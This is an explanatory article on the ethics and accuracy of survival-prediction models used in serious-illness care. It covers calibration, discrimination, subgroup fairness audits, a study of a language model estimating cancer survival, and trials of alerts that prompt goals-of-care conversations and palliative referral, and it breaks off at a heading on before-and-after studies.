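# Ethical issues in using survival predictions for care decisions in serious illness

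## What survival predictions are and which decisions they inform

A survival prediction is an estimate of how long a person is likely to live, or of the chance that the person will die within a stated period. Doctors have long made these estimates from experience. Hospitals can now also compute them from electronic health records using survival models, which are statistical or machine-learning models that use a person's data to estimate their chance of being alive at each future time. In serious illness, these estimates can affect whether a doctor raises the subject of dying, whether a patient has a harsh treatment, and whether a screening test or a daily tablet is still worthwhile. A bad estimate, or a good one used wrongly, can deprive someone of a treatment that would have helped or of the chance to prepare for death.

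### From the record to a number

Developers fit a survival model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and then apply it to new patients. The data are mostly what hospitals already collect. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 studies, 51 of which predicted death or survival. Across all 121, the main data source was most often structured health records (51 studies), which include coded diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and laboratory results. Another 23 studies also used clinicians' written notes, and 12 used insurance claims or other administrative data. Only six relied mainly on what patients reported.

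Laboratory results can be more useful than diagnoses for predicting survival. *Improving palliative care with machine learning and routine data* (Storick, O'Herlihy and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that Sahni and colleagues built from the records of 59,848 hospital patients to predict death within a year. Its strongest predictors were age and four blood measurements: urea nitrogen, creatinine, haemoglobin and platelet count. The model performed far worse with diagnoses alone. People with heart failure include some who still walk to the shops and others who cannot leave a chair, and blood tests can partly distinguish between them.

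Survival predictions come in several forms. A survival curve gives the share of similar patients still alive at each future time. The median survival is the time when that share falls to half. A mortality risk score is the estimated chance of death within a fixed period, such as 90 days or one year. Clinicians can read the median and any risk score from the whole curve, but they often get only a single score, from which they cannot rebuild the curve. The End of Life Care Index from Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, predicts death within one year. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) note in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* that various medical centers already use it.

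Discrimination, one of two properties on which statisticians judge survival predictions, is how well a model ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the c-index, the proportion of patient pairs in which the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. A c-index of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For a score that covers a fixed period, the counterpart is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died within the period had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not.

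Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of death will die. A model can rank patients well without being calibrated, or be calibrated without ranking them well. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would keep the ranking the same but make the predicted risks too low. Predicting the ward's average death rate for every patient would be right on average but wouldn't rank them at all. Good ranking is enough to identify the 20 patients on a ward who are most at risk, but a doctor who tells one of them that the risk is "about one in three" also needs the model to be calibrated.

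### A worked example: median survival of 12 months

Suppose that a group of patients has a median survival of 12 months and that the risk of death stays constant. The share alive then halves every 12 months, so after *t* months it is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/12).

A quarter of the patients die within about 5 months, while a quarter live beyond 24 months and a tenth beyond about 40. The long survivors raise the mean to roughly 17 months. On the same curve, the risk of death is 16% at 90 days, 29% at six months and 50% at one year, so the same patient can appear to be at fairly low or high risk depending on the period the developers chose. Under this assumption, a patient who survives the first year has a 50% chance of surviving the next.

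In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) followed 102 people with incurable cancer who were newly referred to oncologists in Sydney. Their median survival was 12 months, and a curve that assumes a constant risk of death fitted the data closely. For each patient, the oncologist had estimated the median survival of a group of similar patients. Half of the patients lived at least as long as estimated, but only 29% of the estimates fell within a third of the patient's actual survival. The researchers called such predictions "well-calibrated but imprecise" and proposed that doctors give ranges instead of a single figure. The range for the middle half of patients would be half to double the median, with a worst case of about a sixth of the median and a best case of three to four times the median. For a median of 12 months, that means 6 to 24 months for the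 middle half, about 2 months for the worst case, and 3 to 4 years for the best.

Some caution is due because the oncologists recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, probably the more straightforward half. Stockler and colleagues also called the curve's good fit fortuitous. Among patients who closely resemble one another, fewer die at the start and more die around the median than the curve predicts.

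### The language of care in serious illness

Palliative care relieves suffering in serious illness, at any stage and alongside other treatment. Hospice is palliative care for people whom doctors expect to die within months, and it usually replaces treatment aimed at the disease itself. In the United States, Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people aged 65 and over, covers hospice for the final six months of life, so a survival estimate helps to decide who can enter. *Hospice services* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that 52.9% of beneficiaries who died in 2024 had used hospice. Their median stay was 19 days and their average stay was almost 100, the same lopsided pattern as in the 12-month example.

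In advance care planning, people discuss and record their values and wishes for future care. Arioz, Allsop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning*, stress that it is voluntary and that people need to revisit it as their health or values change. In a goals-of-care conversation, which some clinicians call a serious illness conversation, a clinician and the patient or family discuss prognosis, priorities and treatment. This conversation often concerns an immediate decision, whereas advance care planning is for a later time when the patient may be unable to speak.

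The "advance" in "advance care planning" means "ahead of time". People write "advanced care planning" so often that Arioz and colleagues included both spellings in their literature search. "Advanced care" sounds like more intensive or technical care, so a patient could easily take an invitation to plan it as an offer of more treatment.

A caregiver is a relative or friend who looks after the patient, whether or not that person has authority to decide for the patient. A surrogate makes decisions for a patient who can no longer make them. Often the caregiver and the surrogate are the same person. But if a daughter manages her father's medicines every day and he has named his brother to speak for him, she is the caregiver and the brother is the surrogate.

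### Why hospitals wanted models

The case for models starts with clinicians, who tend to expect patients to live longer than they do. White, Reid and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, gathered 42 studies with more than 12,000 estimates. When clinicians predicted a length of time, their estimates were too long in thirteen comparisons and too short in five. Pooling the studies would give a median prediction of 44 days against an actual survival of 25, though the reviewers warned that the studies differed too much for the pooled result to be reliable. They found no profession consistently more accurate than the others.

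Doctors' optimism is clearest when patients are already close to death. The oncologists in Stockler's study, whose patients had a year to live on average, erred about equally in both directions. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, clinicians underestimated survival for 87 patients and overestimated it for 46. So the usual statement that doctors overestimate survival holds less well for outpatients who may have many months left, the patients an early-warning model is supposed to find.

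Late referral is better established. *Duration of palliative care before death in international routine practice* (Jordan, Allsop and colleagues, 2020) combined 169 studies from 23 countries and found that palliative care began a median of 18.9 days before death. The reviewers weighted each study by its number of patients, so the largest studies dominate that figure. The median is still far short of the three to four months they judged necessary for the full benefit. People with cancer had 15 days of palliative care and people with other diseases only 6.

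Clinicians already had a quick way of looking further ahead, the "surprise question", in which they ask themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died in the coming year. A "no" marks the patient as someone who may need palliative care. Lynn and colleagues proposed it for that purpose, according to *The utility of the surprise question*, and it has since become a common forecasting tool. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, pooled data on 68,829 patients in 56 groups. Clinicians had answered "no" for 69% of the patients who died within the period in question. But only 40% of the patients who received a "no" died in that period.

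One problem with the surprise question is that clinicians differ in what surprises them. Its wording is meant to counter optimism by making the clinician consider whether death is possible rather than likely. White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021), in *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, tested this on 250 general practitioners in six European countries, who answered the question for 20 invented patients and also estimated each one's chance of dying within a year. On average, the doctors were consistently unsurprised only when they put the risk at about 50% or higher, which means they were judging death to be likely. The figure was 41% in the Netherlands and 57% in Italy. More than half of the doctors also answered inconsistently, saying they would be surprised if one patient died but not if another died whom they had given a lower risk.

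A computed score at least applies the same rule to everyone. *Improving palliative care with deep learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known early attempt at one, a deep neural network (a model made of many layers of simple calculations) trained at Stanford on the records of about 177,000 patients. Its 13,654 possible inputs covered age, sex, race and ethnicity, and counts of diagnosis, procedure, prescription and visit codes over the previous year, with finer divisions for recent months. The average patient had values for 74 of them. The model estimated the probability of death 3 to 12 months ahead. The window started at 3 months because palliative care takes time to arrange, and ended at 12 because longer forecasts are harder and specialist staff are scarce. Each night the software scored every patient in the hospital and sent the palliative care team a list.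 A doctor then read the patients' charts and decided whether to offer consultations.

Avati and colleagues wanted to find people who needed palliative care, but acknowledged that they were predicting death instead, because medical records show who died but don't directly record who needed palliative care. The palliative care team reviewed the charts of 50 high-scoring patients and judged every one suitable for referral, including those who had lived longer than a year. This suggests that the model flagged suitable patients, but the review did not test whether it missed people who were in pain or distress but not about to die. The model also missed many patients who did die. When the researchers set the cut-off so that nine in ten flagged patients died, it caught only about a third of the deaths.

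In one of their printed examples, a patient whose rectal cancer had spread to the liver received a score of 0.91 from the model but did not die within the year. The number of scans influenced the score more than any other factor, including either cancer diagnosis. That number reflects both how ill a patient is and how readily doctors order scans.

### Three uses of one estimate

Most of this work is meant to prompt a conversation about a patient's wishes. Of the 41 studies in the review by Arioz and colleagues, 39 aimed to identify people who might benefit from advance care planning. The hospital sets a threshold score above which patients are flagged, and a clinician decides how to respond to each flag. For this use, ranking patients correctly by their risk of death matters most. A false alarm may do little harm, since a person with a serious illness can benefit from discussing their wishes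 even with years to live.

Using survival predictions to choose treatment raises different problems. A surgeon may ask whether a frail patient will live long enough to recover from an operation, or an oncologist whether to offer another round of chemotherapy. An estimate that is too low can deprive the patient of months or years of life. Survival models also describe what happened to similar patients under the treatment they received, while the decision depends on what would happen under each alternative. Scores can come to be used this way without anyone planning it. According to the University of Maryland School of Public Health's *In matters of life and death, AI brings significant pros and cons*, palliative care staff whom Mika Hamer and colleagues interviewed saw prediction tools as a useful screen but feared that insurers might use the results to deny care.

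Decisions about prevention depend on the later part of the survival curve. Cancer screening and many long-term medicines impose burdens immediately but help only after a delay, called the time to benefit. If that delay is 24 months and the patient's median survival is 12, the constant-risk example implies that three in four such patients will die before the measure can help them. A doctor cannot work out that proportion from a 90-day or one-year risk score without assuming a shape for the rest of the curve. Yet developers mostly build for short horizons. Only three of the 121 studies that Zaidi and colleagues reviewed made predictions solely for a period longer than a year.

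## How accurate the predictions are, and for whom

Many survival models rank seriously ill patients well by the usual measure, the AUC. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Short-Term Mortality Prediction Models for Patients With Cancer*, reviewed 15 studies of models that predict death within a year or less and found AUCs from 0.72 to 0.92. But they rated 12 studies at high or unclear risk of bias, mainly because of how the developers had analysed their data. They considered none of the models ready for clinical use. Only two studies tested an existing model on new patients. Six reported only the AUC. Four reported sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model predicted, which ranged from 27% to 91%.

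Plain accuracy can mislead even more. If 10% of patients die, a program that predicts survival for everyone is right 90% of the time and finds none of the patients who will die.

### What a good average means for one patient

An AUC of 0.82 means only that the model put 82% of pairs of patients in the right order. Many of those pairs are easy to order, such as a 90-year-old with kidney failure and a 66-year-old with mild arthritis. The AUC does not measure how likely either patient is to die, or how well the model separates two patients who seem equally ill, which is usually harder.

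Calibration is closer to what a patient wants to know, but a calibrated risk is still the death rate among people who match the patient on the facts the model uses. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people aged 80 will die within a year. A model that uses only age gives each of them a 20% risk and is perfectly calibrated. A second model adds a blood test and divides them into 50 people with a 36% risk and 50 with a 4% risk, and it is perfectly calibrated too. A woman with a bad blood result has a 20% risk under the first model and a 36% risk under the second, and neither figure is a mistake. The 36% is more useful because it takes account of more facts about her, but another test could change her estimate again.

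### Epic's index outside the company's own tests

Epic's End of Life Care Index scores each adult patient from 0 to 100, based on age, sex, insurance status, laboratory results, diagnoses and medicines. Epic reported AUCs of 0.89 to 0.90 at three sites, and 0.86 for patients with cancer. Gensheimer and colleagues compared the index with their own group's model in 1,399 adults with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread) who attended Stanford's outpatient clinics in 2021 and 2022. Of the 1,283 patients whose status was known after a year, 297 (23%) had died. The AUC was 0.73 for Epic's index and 0.82 for the Stanford group's model.

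The Stanford model had large advantages over Epic's index. Its developers trained it on patients with metastatic cancer from the same health system, using 4,279 inputs that included phrases from doctors' notes. Epic's index doesn't use cancer stage, because hospitals don't reliably record it in coded form. Gensheimer and colleagues also expected their model to work poorly at another hospital. So the comparison is better evidence that Epic's figure did not hold for these patients than that hospitals in general should build their own models.

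Epic treats a score of 45 or more as high risk. In the Stanford clinics, 484 patients reached that threshold, and 186 of them (38%) died within the year. The researchers compared this group with the 484 patients the Stanford model rated at highest risk, and reported that 65% of the second group died. That cannot be right, because it would mean about 315 deaths, and only 297 patients died in total. Their other figures, including a sensitivity of 75%, imply about 223 deaths, or 46%. The Stanford model still did better, but by about 8 percentage points rather than 27.

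Erica Frechman and colleagues tested the index on a very different population, adults aged 65 and over living in the community who received care from one health system in the south-eastern United States. Their study covered discrimination, calibration and fairness (IMPACT Collaboratory, *Career Development Awardee Frechman explores Epic End of Life Care Index*, 2025). Of the 215,731 people, 2.7% died within a year, and the AUC was 0.82. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined these two validations with one of 871 cancer inpatients at Northwestern University, where the AUC was 0.71. The pooled AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.89 for Epic's own pooled results. The three studies differed so much that the pooled figure is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

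The AUC was higher among older adults in the community partly because their health varies more. Most are fairly well and a few are very ill, so pairs of people are easier to rank by risk than in a clinic where everyone has metastatic cancer. But the higher AUC did not mean that the index identified more of the deaths. The table applies the published results to 1,000 people in each population, with numbers rounded.

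| Per 1,000 people | Aged 65 and over, threshold 15 | Aged 65 and over, threshold 45 | Metastatic cancer, threshold 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die within a year | 27 | 27 | 230 |
| Flagged | 130 | 28 | 380 |
| Flagged and die | 15 | 6 | 145 |
| Die without a flag | 12 | 21 | 85 |

At a threshold of 45, the index missed more than three-quarters of the deaths among older adults in the community. At 15, the other threshold Epic suggests, it identified more than half of the deaths, but about seven of every eight people it flagged survived the year. A hospital has to decide which error matters more for its purpose, because the AUC doesn't measure that.

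There is less evidence on calibration. Patel and colleagues could not pool calibration results for Epic's tools because most studies did not report them. Epic tells its customers that the score is not a calibrated probability. Among people who scored 45 or more, 22% of the older adults and 38% of the cancer patients died within a year, so a doctor who read the scores as percentages would be too pessimistic on average in both groups. Unrecorded deaths may explain part of the gap among the cancer patients, since Gensheimer and colleagues warn that hospital and government records miss some deaths, which makes any model seem to overpredict deaths.

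### Asking a general language model

Patients have no access to most hospital scores, but anyone can ask a chatbot how long they have to live. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate the answers might be. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, used records from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset of patients whose tumours had undergone genetic sequencing, and from Providence, a network of 51 hospitals in seven US states. Both sets covered lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic and prostate cancer.

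Software turned each record into a short description of the patient, with details such as age, sex, cancer stage, mutations and earlier treatment. The language model then estimated the patient's chance of being alive at six-month intervals over ten years. The main results are for GPT-5.6-Sol, which the researchers chose from nine OpenAI models after a preliminary comparison. They compared it with a random survival forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each cancer in each dataset.

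For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, the language model's estimates were wrong by 2.35 years on average and the trained model's by 2.16. Both errors are large, given that these patients' records covered only 2.5 years on average, from sequencing to death or last contact. The error figures are approximate because about half of the patients were still alive at last contact, and the researchers had to estimate when they would die.

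The language model ranked patients less well than the trained model for every cancer in both datasets. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its average error was smaller than the trained model's (5.52 years against 6.58), but its c-index, which measures ranking, was lower (0.75 against 0.82). General knowledge about a disease helps a lot in estimating a typical survival time, but less in judging whether a particular patient will do better or worse than others.

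The paper contradicts itself on calibration. Its results section reports that the language model failed the calibration test for every cancer in both datasets, but its discussion calls the model well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence. The supplementary table supports the results section. The test checks whether deaths fall along the predicted survival curves as they should. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a failure. The language model's p-value was 0.01 in one of the ten combinations of cancer and dataset and below 0.001 in the other nine. The trained model passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD and for pancreatic cancer at Providence.

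With thousands of patients, a model can fail such a test because of small errors, so the direction of the errors is more informative. For nearly all the cancers, the language model underestimated survival more at longer horizons, so someone who asked about the next ten years would tend to get too pessimistic an answer. Estimates for the same patient varied little when the question was repeated, typically by about three months.

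The information the user enters matters much more. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, the c-index was 0.52, barely better than chance, when the description contained only age, sex and smoking history. It was 0.70 with only the stage of the disease and whether it had progressed, close to the 0.72 reached with the full description. A patient who knows those two facts can therefore get most of the model's ability to rank patients by survival. However, the researchers tested orderly summaries of medical records, and a frightened person's own account may leave out more or get things wrong.

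### Deaths that come with little warning

A model can rank patients well overall and still raise its estimate too late for some of them. At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm estimated each week the risk of death within 180 days for cancer patients with upcoming appointments. It ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.89. In *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization*, Parikh, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined the scores of 3,280 patients over their last six months of life and sorted the patients into two groups by how their scores changed. In one group, 63.9% of the patients, the risk was higher from the start and rose steadily. In the other 36.1%, the average risk stayed low until about 30 days before death and then climbed sharply.

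The score could not give useful early warning for patients whose risk rose late, because six months before death they looked much like patients who survived. A hospital could lower its threshold enough to flag them, but it would also flag many people who were not close to dying.

The researchers called these trajectories "unpredictable", which somewhat overstates their evidence. The scores came from one algorithm using coded health record data. Patients with late-rising risk had fewer appointments near death, and so probably fewer blood tests that could have revealed a decline. A daughter who saw that her father had stopped eating might have recognized his decline earlier. Still, some patients in this group had frequent appointments, so more testing would probably not have revealed every decline in time.

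After adjustment for other characteristics, patients whose risk rose steadily had 1.87 times the other group's odds of entering hospice. They were also less likely to die in hospital or to enter intensive care in their last 30 days. Parikh and colleagues warn that relying on scores could delay care for the other group, and suggest offering those patients palliative care from around the time of diagnosis, without waiting for an algorithm. But the study identified these patients only after they had died, so a clinic that wanted to reach them in time would have to offer palliative care to many patients with low scores.

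### How errors come to fall on some groups

A model can be right on average and still be wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group of people. This can happen because of the outcome developers choose to predict (the label), the people whose records they use (selection), the care those people received (historical care), or how a hospital uses the score (deployment).

The best-known example of a bad label comes from a widely used health insurance algorithm, which took spending on a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it underestimated the illness of Black patients compared with similar White patients. Lu, Sattler and colleagues explain in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (2022) that this happened because less money had historically been spent on Black patients' care.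 Death is a more reliable label than spending, but it is only a stand-in for the need for palliative care, and health systems do not learn of every death. If they miss more deaths in one community than in another, developers will count some of its dead as survivors, and the model will underestimate the risk for people from that community.

A model can learn only from the patients included in its data. The developers of Stanford's metastatic cancer model left out anyone who lacked a clinical note, a laboratory result or a procedure code. This was a sensible way to exclude people who received their care elsewhere, but it may also have excluded people who struggled to get care at all. Tests of a model can also include too few patients from a group to show how accurate it is for them. In the comparison by Gensheimer and colleagues, only 32 of the 1,283 patients were recorded as Black. Epic's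 index had an AUC of 0.75 for these patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.94, so it could be excellent for Black patients or only slightly better than chance.

Past care can bias predictions in either direction. People whom doctors tested less have less complete records, so their illness may be recorded late and their risk may look too low. People who received worse treatment may have died sooner, and a model trained on their records will predict shorter survival for similar patients who could now receive better treatment. Checking calibration within each group will not reveal this problem, because the predictions match the deaths that poor care helped to cause.

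The Stanford cancer model's predictions depend partly on features of past care that have little to do with biology. The phrase "total by" in a patient's notes lowered the predicted survival. Doctors often used it when adding up tumour sizes, mainly for patients in clinical trials, many of whom had already tried the standard treatments. A billing code for advance care planning was also among the strongest reasons for a shorter prediction in 406 patients. Both help indicate how ill someone is, but they also depend on which patients doctors enrolled in trials or talked to about dying.

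How a prediction is used determines which errors do harm. Patients whose risk of death is underestimated miss out on a conversation about their care if only high scores prompt the offer, while overestimates harm patients when doctors use the score to withhold treatment. For this reason, one clinician in Lu and colleagues' survey doubted that a model could be fair or unfair in itself.

### The Stanford audit of 2022

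Lu and colleagues carried out one of the more detailed public checks of this kind, on two models that Stanford was using or considering for advance care planning. The models were Epic's index and Stanford's own model for hospital patients, which estimated the risk of death 3 to 12 months ahead and was separate from the metastatic cancer model. To avoid waiting a year or more to see who died, the auditors used the surprise question. They asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if each patient died within the next two years in primary care, or the next year in hospital, and counted "no" as a positive label.

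| Setting and model | Patient records | Flagged | Share of clinicians' positives flagged | Share of flags clinicians agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic (threshold 15) | 338 | 9% | 37% | 83% |
| Cancer inpatients, Epic (threshold 45) | 150 | 21% | 27% | 88% |
| Cancer inpatients, Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| General hospital medicine, Epic (threshold 45) | 305 | 11% | 20% | 76% |
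| General hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% | 80% |

Clinicians agreed with most of the flags from both models, but Epic's index did not flag most of the patients they were worried about. The comparison somewhat favours the Stanford model, because the clinicians could see its flags when they answered, and one clinician occasionally looked at them.

The audit also found that Epic's scores were too low. Clinicians gave 105 "no" answers to the surprise question for the cancer inpatients, three times the 35 deaths expected if the scores are read as probabilities. Much of that gap may come from the surprise question itself, because in the pooled research by Gupta and colleagues, only about 40% of the patients who received a "no" died within the period. At that rate, there would have been about 42 deaths here, not far above 35. The share could well be higher among cancer inpatients,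 and nobody can say how far off the scores were without knowing how many patients died.

The most troubling subgroup result was for Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was recorded as "Other". Among the cancer inpatients in this group, Epic's index flagged 2 of the 22 whom clinicians had marked as positive (2 of the 9 women and none of the 13 men). Among all cancer inpatients marked as positive, it flagged 28 of 105. An analysis by sex alone would not have shown this, because the auditors found no difference between men and women overall.

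The finding warrants further investigation but does not prove bias. If the index had a 27% chance of flagging each of the 13 men, the same as its overall rate, it would have missed all of them about 2% of the time. But the auditors looked at many subgroups, and any such search will turn up some striking results by chance. Some patients also appeared more than once because they had returned to hospital, so the 13 records may represent fewer than 13 men. The labels came from just two oncologists. Lu and colleagues thought it more likely that the index had underestimated these patients' risk than that the doctors had overestimated it, but acknowledged that they could not be sure.

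The results also differed by age. The index flagged none of the 11 cancer inpatients aged 20 to 40 whom the oncologists marked as positive. In primary care, among patients marked as positive, it flagged 13 of 16 in their nineties but only 1 of 15 in their seventies. For Black, Native American and Pacific Islander patients, the numbers were mostly too small to support any conclusion.

The audit took an average of 115 person-hours in each of the three settings, over 8 to 10 months. Analysis took the most time, at 48 hours, and a scheme that gave clinicians chocolates for answering took another 24. Lu and colleagues estimated that a repeat would need about 75 hours, which is little time for a large hospital. All ten staff they surveyed said that results for subgroups would affect their decision to use a model, but eight named poor demographic data as a barrier, which more hours of analysis would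 not fix.

### Newer checks on subgroups

Later studies have not settled whether Epic's scores are too low for Hispanic patients. Gensheimer and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.71 for the 163 Hispanic patients in their cancer clinics and 0.74 for the others, a small difference with overlapping confidence intervals. But AUC within a group measures only how well the index ranks that group's patients against each other. It cannot show whether the scores are too low for the whole group, leaving too few of its members above the threshold. To detect that error, researchers need to compare predicted with actual deaths in each group, or count how many of the people who died had been flagged.

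In the same study, the models' performance differed most clearly by age. The AUC of Epic's index fell from 0.81 among patients aged 60 or younger to 0.70 among those aged 73 or older. The Stanford model's AUC fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

Differences in health can matter as much for accuracy as differences in race or sex. *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model* describes a tool that predicts death within six months in long-term care facilities. The tool was 85% accurate for residents who had become better at everyday tasks since admission, which staff usually take as a good sign. Some of these residents were still at high risk, perhaps because they had only partly recovered from a serious illness or were having a brief rally before death. If few of these residents died, the tool could have missed many of the deaths and still been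 85% accurate.

It is still unclear whether general language models make more errors for some groups of patients than for others. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues had the age, sex and recorded race of thousands of patients but did not compare the models' performance across demographic groups.

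## Using a risk score to prompt conversations about care

When a hospital uses survival predictions to prompt conversations, a model scores each patient, software sends an alert when a score passes the threshold, and a clinician decides whether to start a goals-of-care conversation or offer palliative care. The hope is that the patient's later care will better fit their wishes. At every step, some patients do not go on to the next, and researchers have studied the early steps far more closely than whether later care fits patients' wishes.

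### The City of Hope alert

City of Hope, a cancer centre in southern California, launched such an alert in February 2021. Its model estimates the risk of death within 90 days from demographic details, diagnoses, and six months of laboratory results and bedside measurements. The alert prompted clinical social workers to help hospital patients complete an advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes for future treatment or names someone to make decisions on their behalf. It appeared when a social worker opened the chart of a patient who had no advance directive and a score above the threshold.

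Over the next eight months, 9.8% of the patients in this group died within 90 days. The alert's precision, the share of flagged patients who died within that time, was 44.1%. Its recall, or sensitivity, was 34%. So for every 1,000 hospital stays, the alert flagged about 76 patients, including 33 of the 98 who died within 90 days. A high score produced no alert until a social worker opened the chart, so the table also shows what the score alone would have flagged.

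| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Score above threshold | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 125 | 76 |
| Flagged and die within 90 days | 47 | 33 |
| Flagged and live longer | 78 | 43 |
| Die without a flag | 51 | 65 |

Of the 65 patients who died without an alert, 51 had scored below the threshold. The other 14 had high enough scores, but no social worker opened their charts. High-scoring patients with unopened charts were less ill than those whose charts social workers opened, and 14 of the 49 died (29%), compared with 44%. The social workers were already finding many of the sickest patients through team meetings and referrals, and might have reached some of the 33 without any alert. City of Hope had no comparison group that could show how many.

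The hospital had chosen the threshold to get a precision of about 50%, based on a trial run in 2020 in which 15% of patients died within 90 days. After the launch, the death rate was lower and precision was only 38%, although the score ranked patients almost as well as before. When fewer patients die, the same threshold produces more false alarms for each death it correctly predicts.

Some problems were unrelated to the model. The alert often appeared before clinical social workers (CSWs) had read a new patient's chart, and many dismissed it by choosing "I am not the assigned CSW", which silenced it for seven days. The hospital later added an option that silenced it for three hours. A second alert prompted doctors to order a consultation as they opened a chart. Doctors accepted the order but closed the chart before signing the order, so it was lost.

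### What each kind of error costs a patient

The 43 patients who lived longer than 90 days are false alarms only by the model's definition. A patient who died on day 100 probably needed the conversation as much as one who died on day 80. Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, found that oncology clinicians thought most of the patients their algorithm flagged were suitable for a conversation. Vu, Steinmann and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, go further and argue that referring patients to palliative care "too early" will hardly harm anyone, because the referral doesn't stop other treatment.

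That argument is sound for the referral. It is weaker when the treatment decisions that follow are included, since many of the researchers who test alerts hope they will reduce chemotherapy near death. If a clinician treats a flag as a certain prediction of how long someone will live, a false alarm can lead the clinician to recommend against treatment that would have helped. An unexpected conversation about dying can also frighten a patient or make them think the team has given up, and it takes time that staff could have spent with someone else.

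The 65 patients who died without an alert may have had treatment they would have refused, or left relatives to guess at their wishes. The alert system does not cause these harms if the patients would have had no conversation without it either. But it could make matters worse if staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance. Errors can also be more common in some groups than in others, so the same groups may repeatedly miss out on these conversations.

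### The University of Pennsylvania trials

The best-known trial, reported in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020), took place in nine cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts with usual care and the clinics switch to the new system in random order, so researchers can compare clinics with and without alerts over the same weeks. The alerts relied on Penn's weekly predictions of death within 180 days. Every Thursday, each clinician received a list of up to six of their highest-risk patients for the following week, excluding anyone whose risk was below 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless the clinician had opted out for that patient. Clinicians also received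 a weekly email showing how many conversations they had held and how they compared with colleagues.

Clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients under usual care and at 15.2% with the new system. The trial included 14,607 patients, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the trial does not show how much the predictions contributed, because no clinic received the reminders and peer comparisons without the algorithm's list. All the clinicians had also already trained to hold these conversations.

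*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks. The increase largely lasted, with conversations at 13.5% of high-risk visits compared with 3.4% under usual care. Conversations also rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits by patients below the 10% threshold, which counts against the worry that clinicians would neglect patients without a flag. Still, 622 of the 1,417 patients who died (44%) were not in the high-risk group.

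Penn kept the text messages and tested two additions to them. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) randomised 4,450 high-risk patients and, separately, their clinical teams. Some teams received weekly peer comparisons, and some patients received a short questionnaire before their visit to prepare them for the conversation. Within six months, 11.2% of patients had a recorded conversation with the text messages alone, 11.5% with either addition and 14.1% with both. The result for both additions together only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049).

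### Trials of referral to palliative care

*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports a cluster-randomised, stepped-wedge trial in 12 nursing units at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota. The tool identified patients likely to need a visit from palliative care specialists, and staff recommended a consultation for those in the intervention group. Consultations were 1.44 times as frequent with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.92). The odds of returning to hospital within 60 or 90 days were also about a quarter lower in the tool group, but the researchers called that evidence exploratory. Their analysis covered 1,717 of the 2,544 patients they had randomised.

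Results were weaker when Mayo tried the idea in primary care. Heinzen, Wilson and colleagues (2023) had set out the plan for this trial in *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*. The algorithm screened 118,049 people and flagged 934. Palliative care specialists read their records and sent a recommendation to the family doctors of 142 patients in the intervention group. The doctors ordered 72 consultations, and 37 patients had completed one by the end of the pilot. Doctors who answered a survey said the usual reason for not pursuing a referral was that the patient was not interested.

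A trial in Tennessee removed some of these steps by making referral to palliative care the default. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, randomised 15 community cancer clinics, which had 562 eligible patients with advanced lung or digestive-tract cancer. In the intervention clinics, a nurse telephoned the patient to offer a palliative care visit unless the oncologist opted out within 48 hours. Oncologists opted out for only 31 of 296 patients, and 166 of the remaining 265 agreed to a visit. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in these clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, against 8.3% in the others. The same algorithm selected patients in both groups of clinics, so the trial shows the value of the default referral and the telephone call but does not test the algorithm.

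### Before-and-after studies

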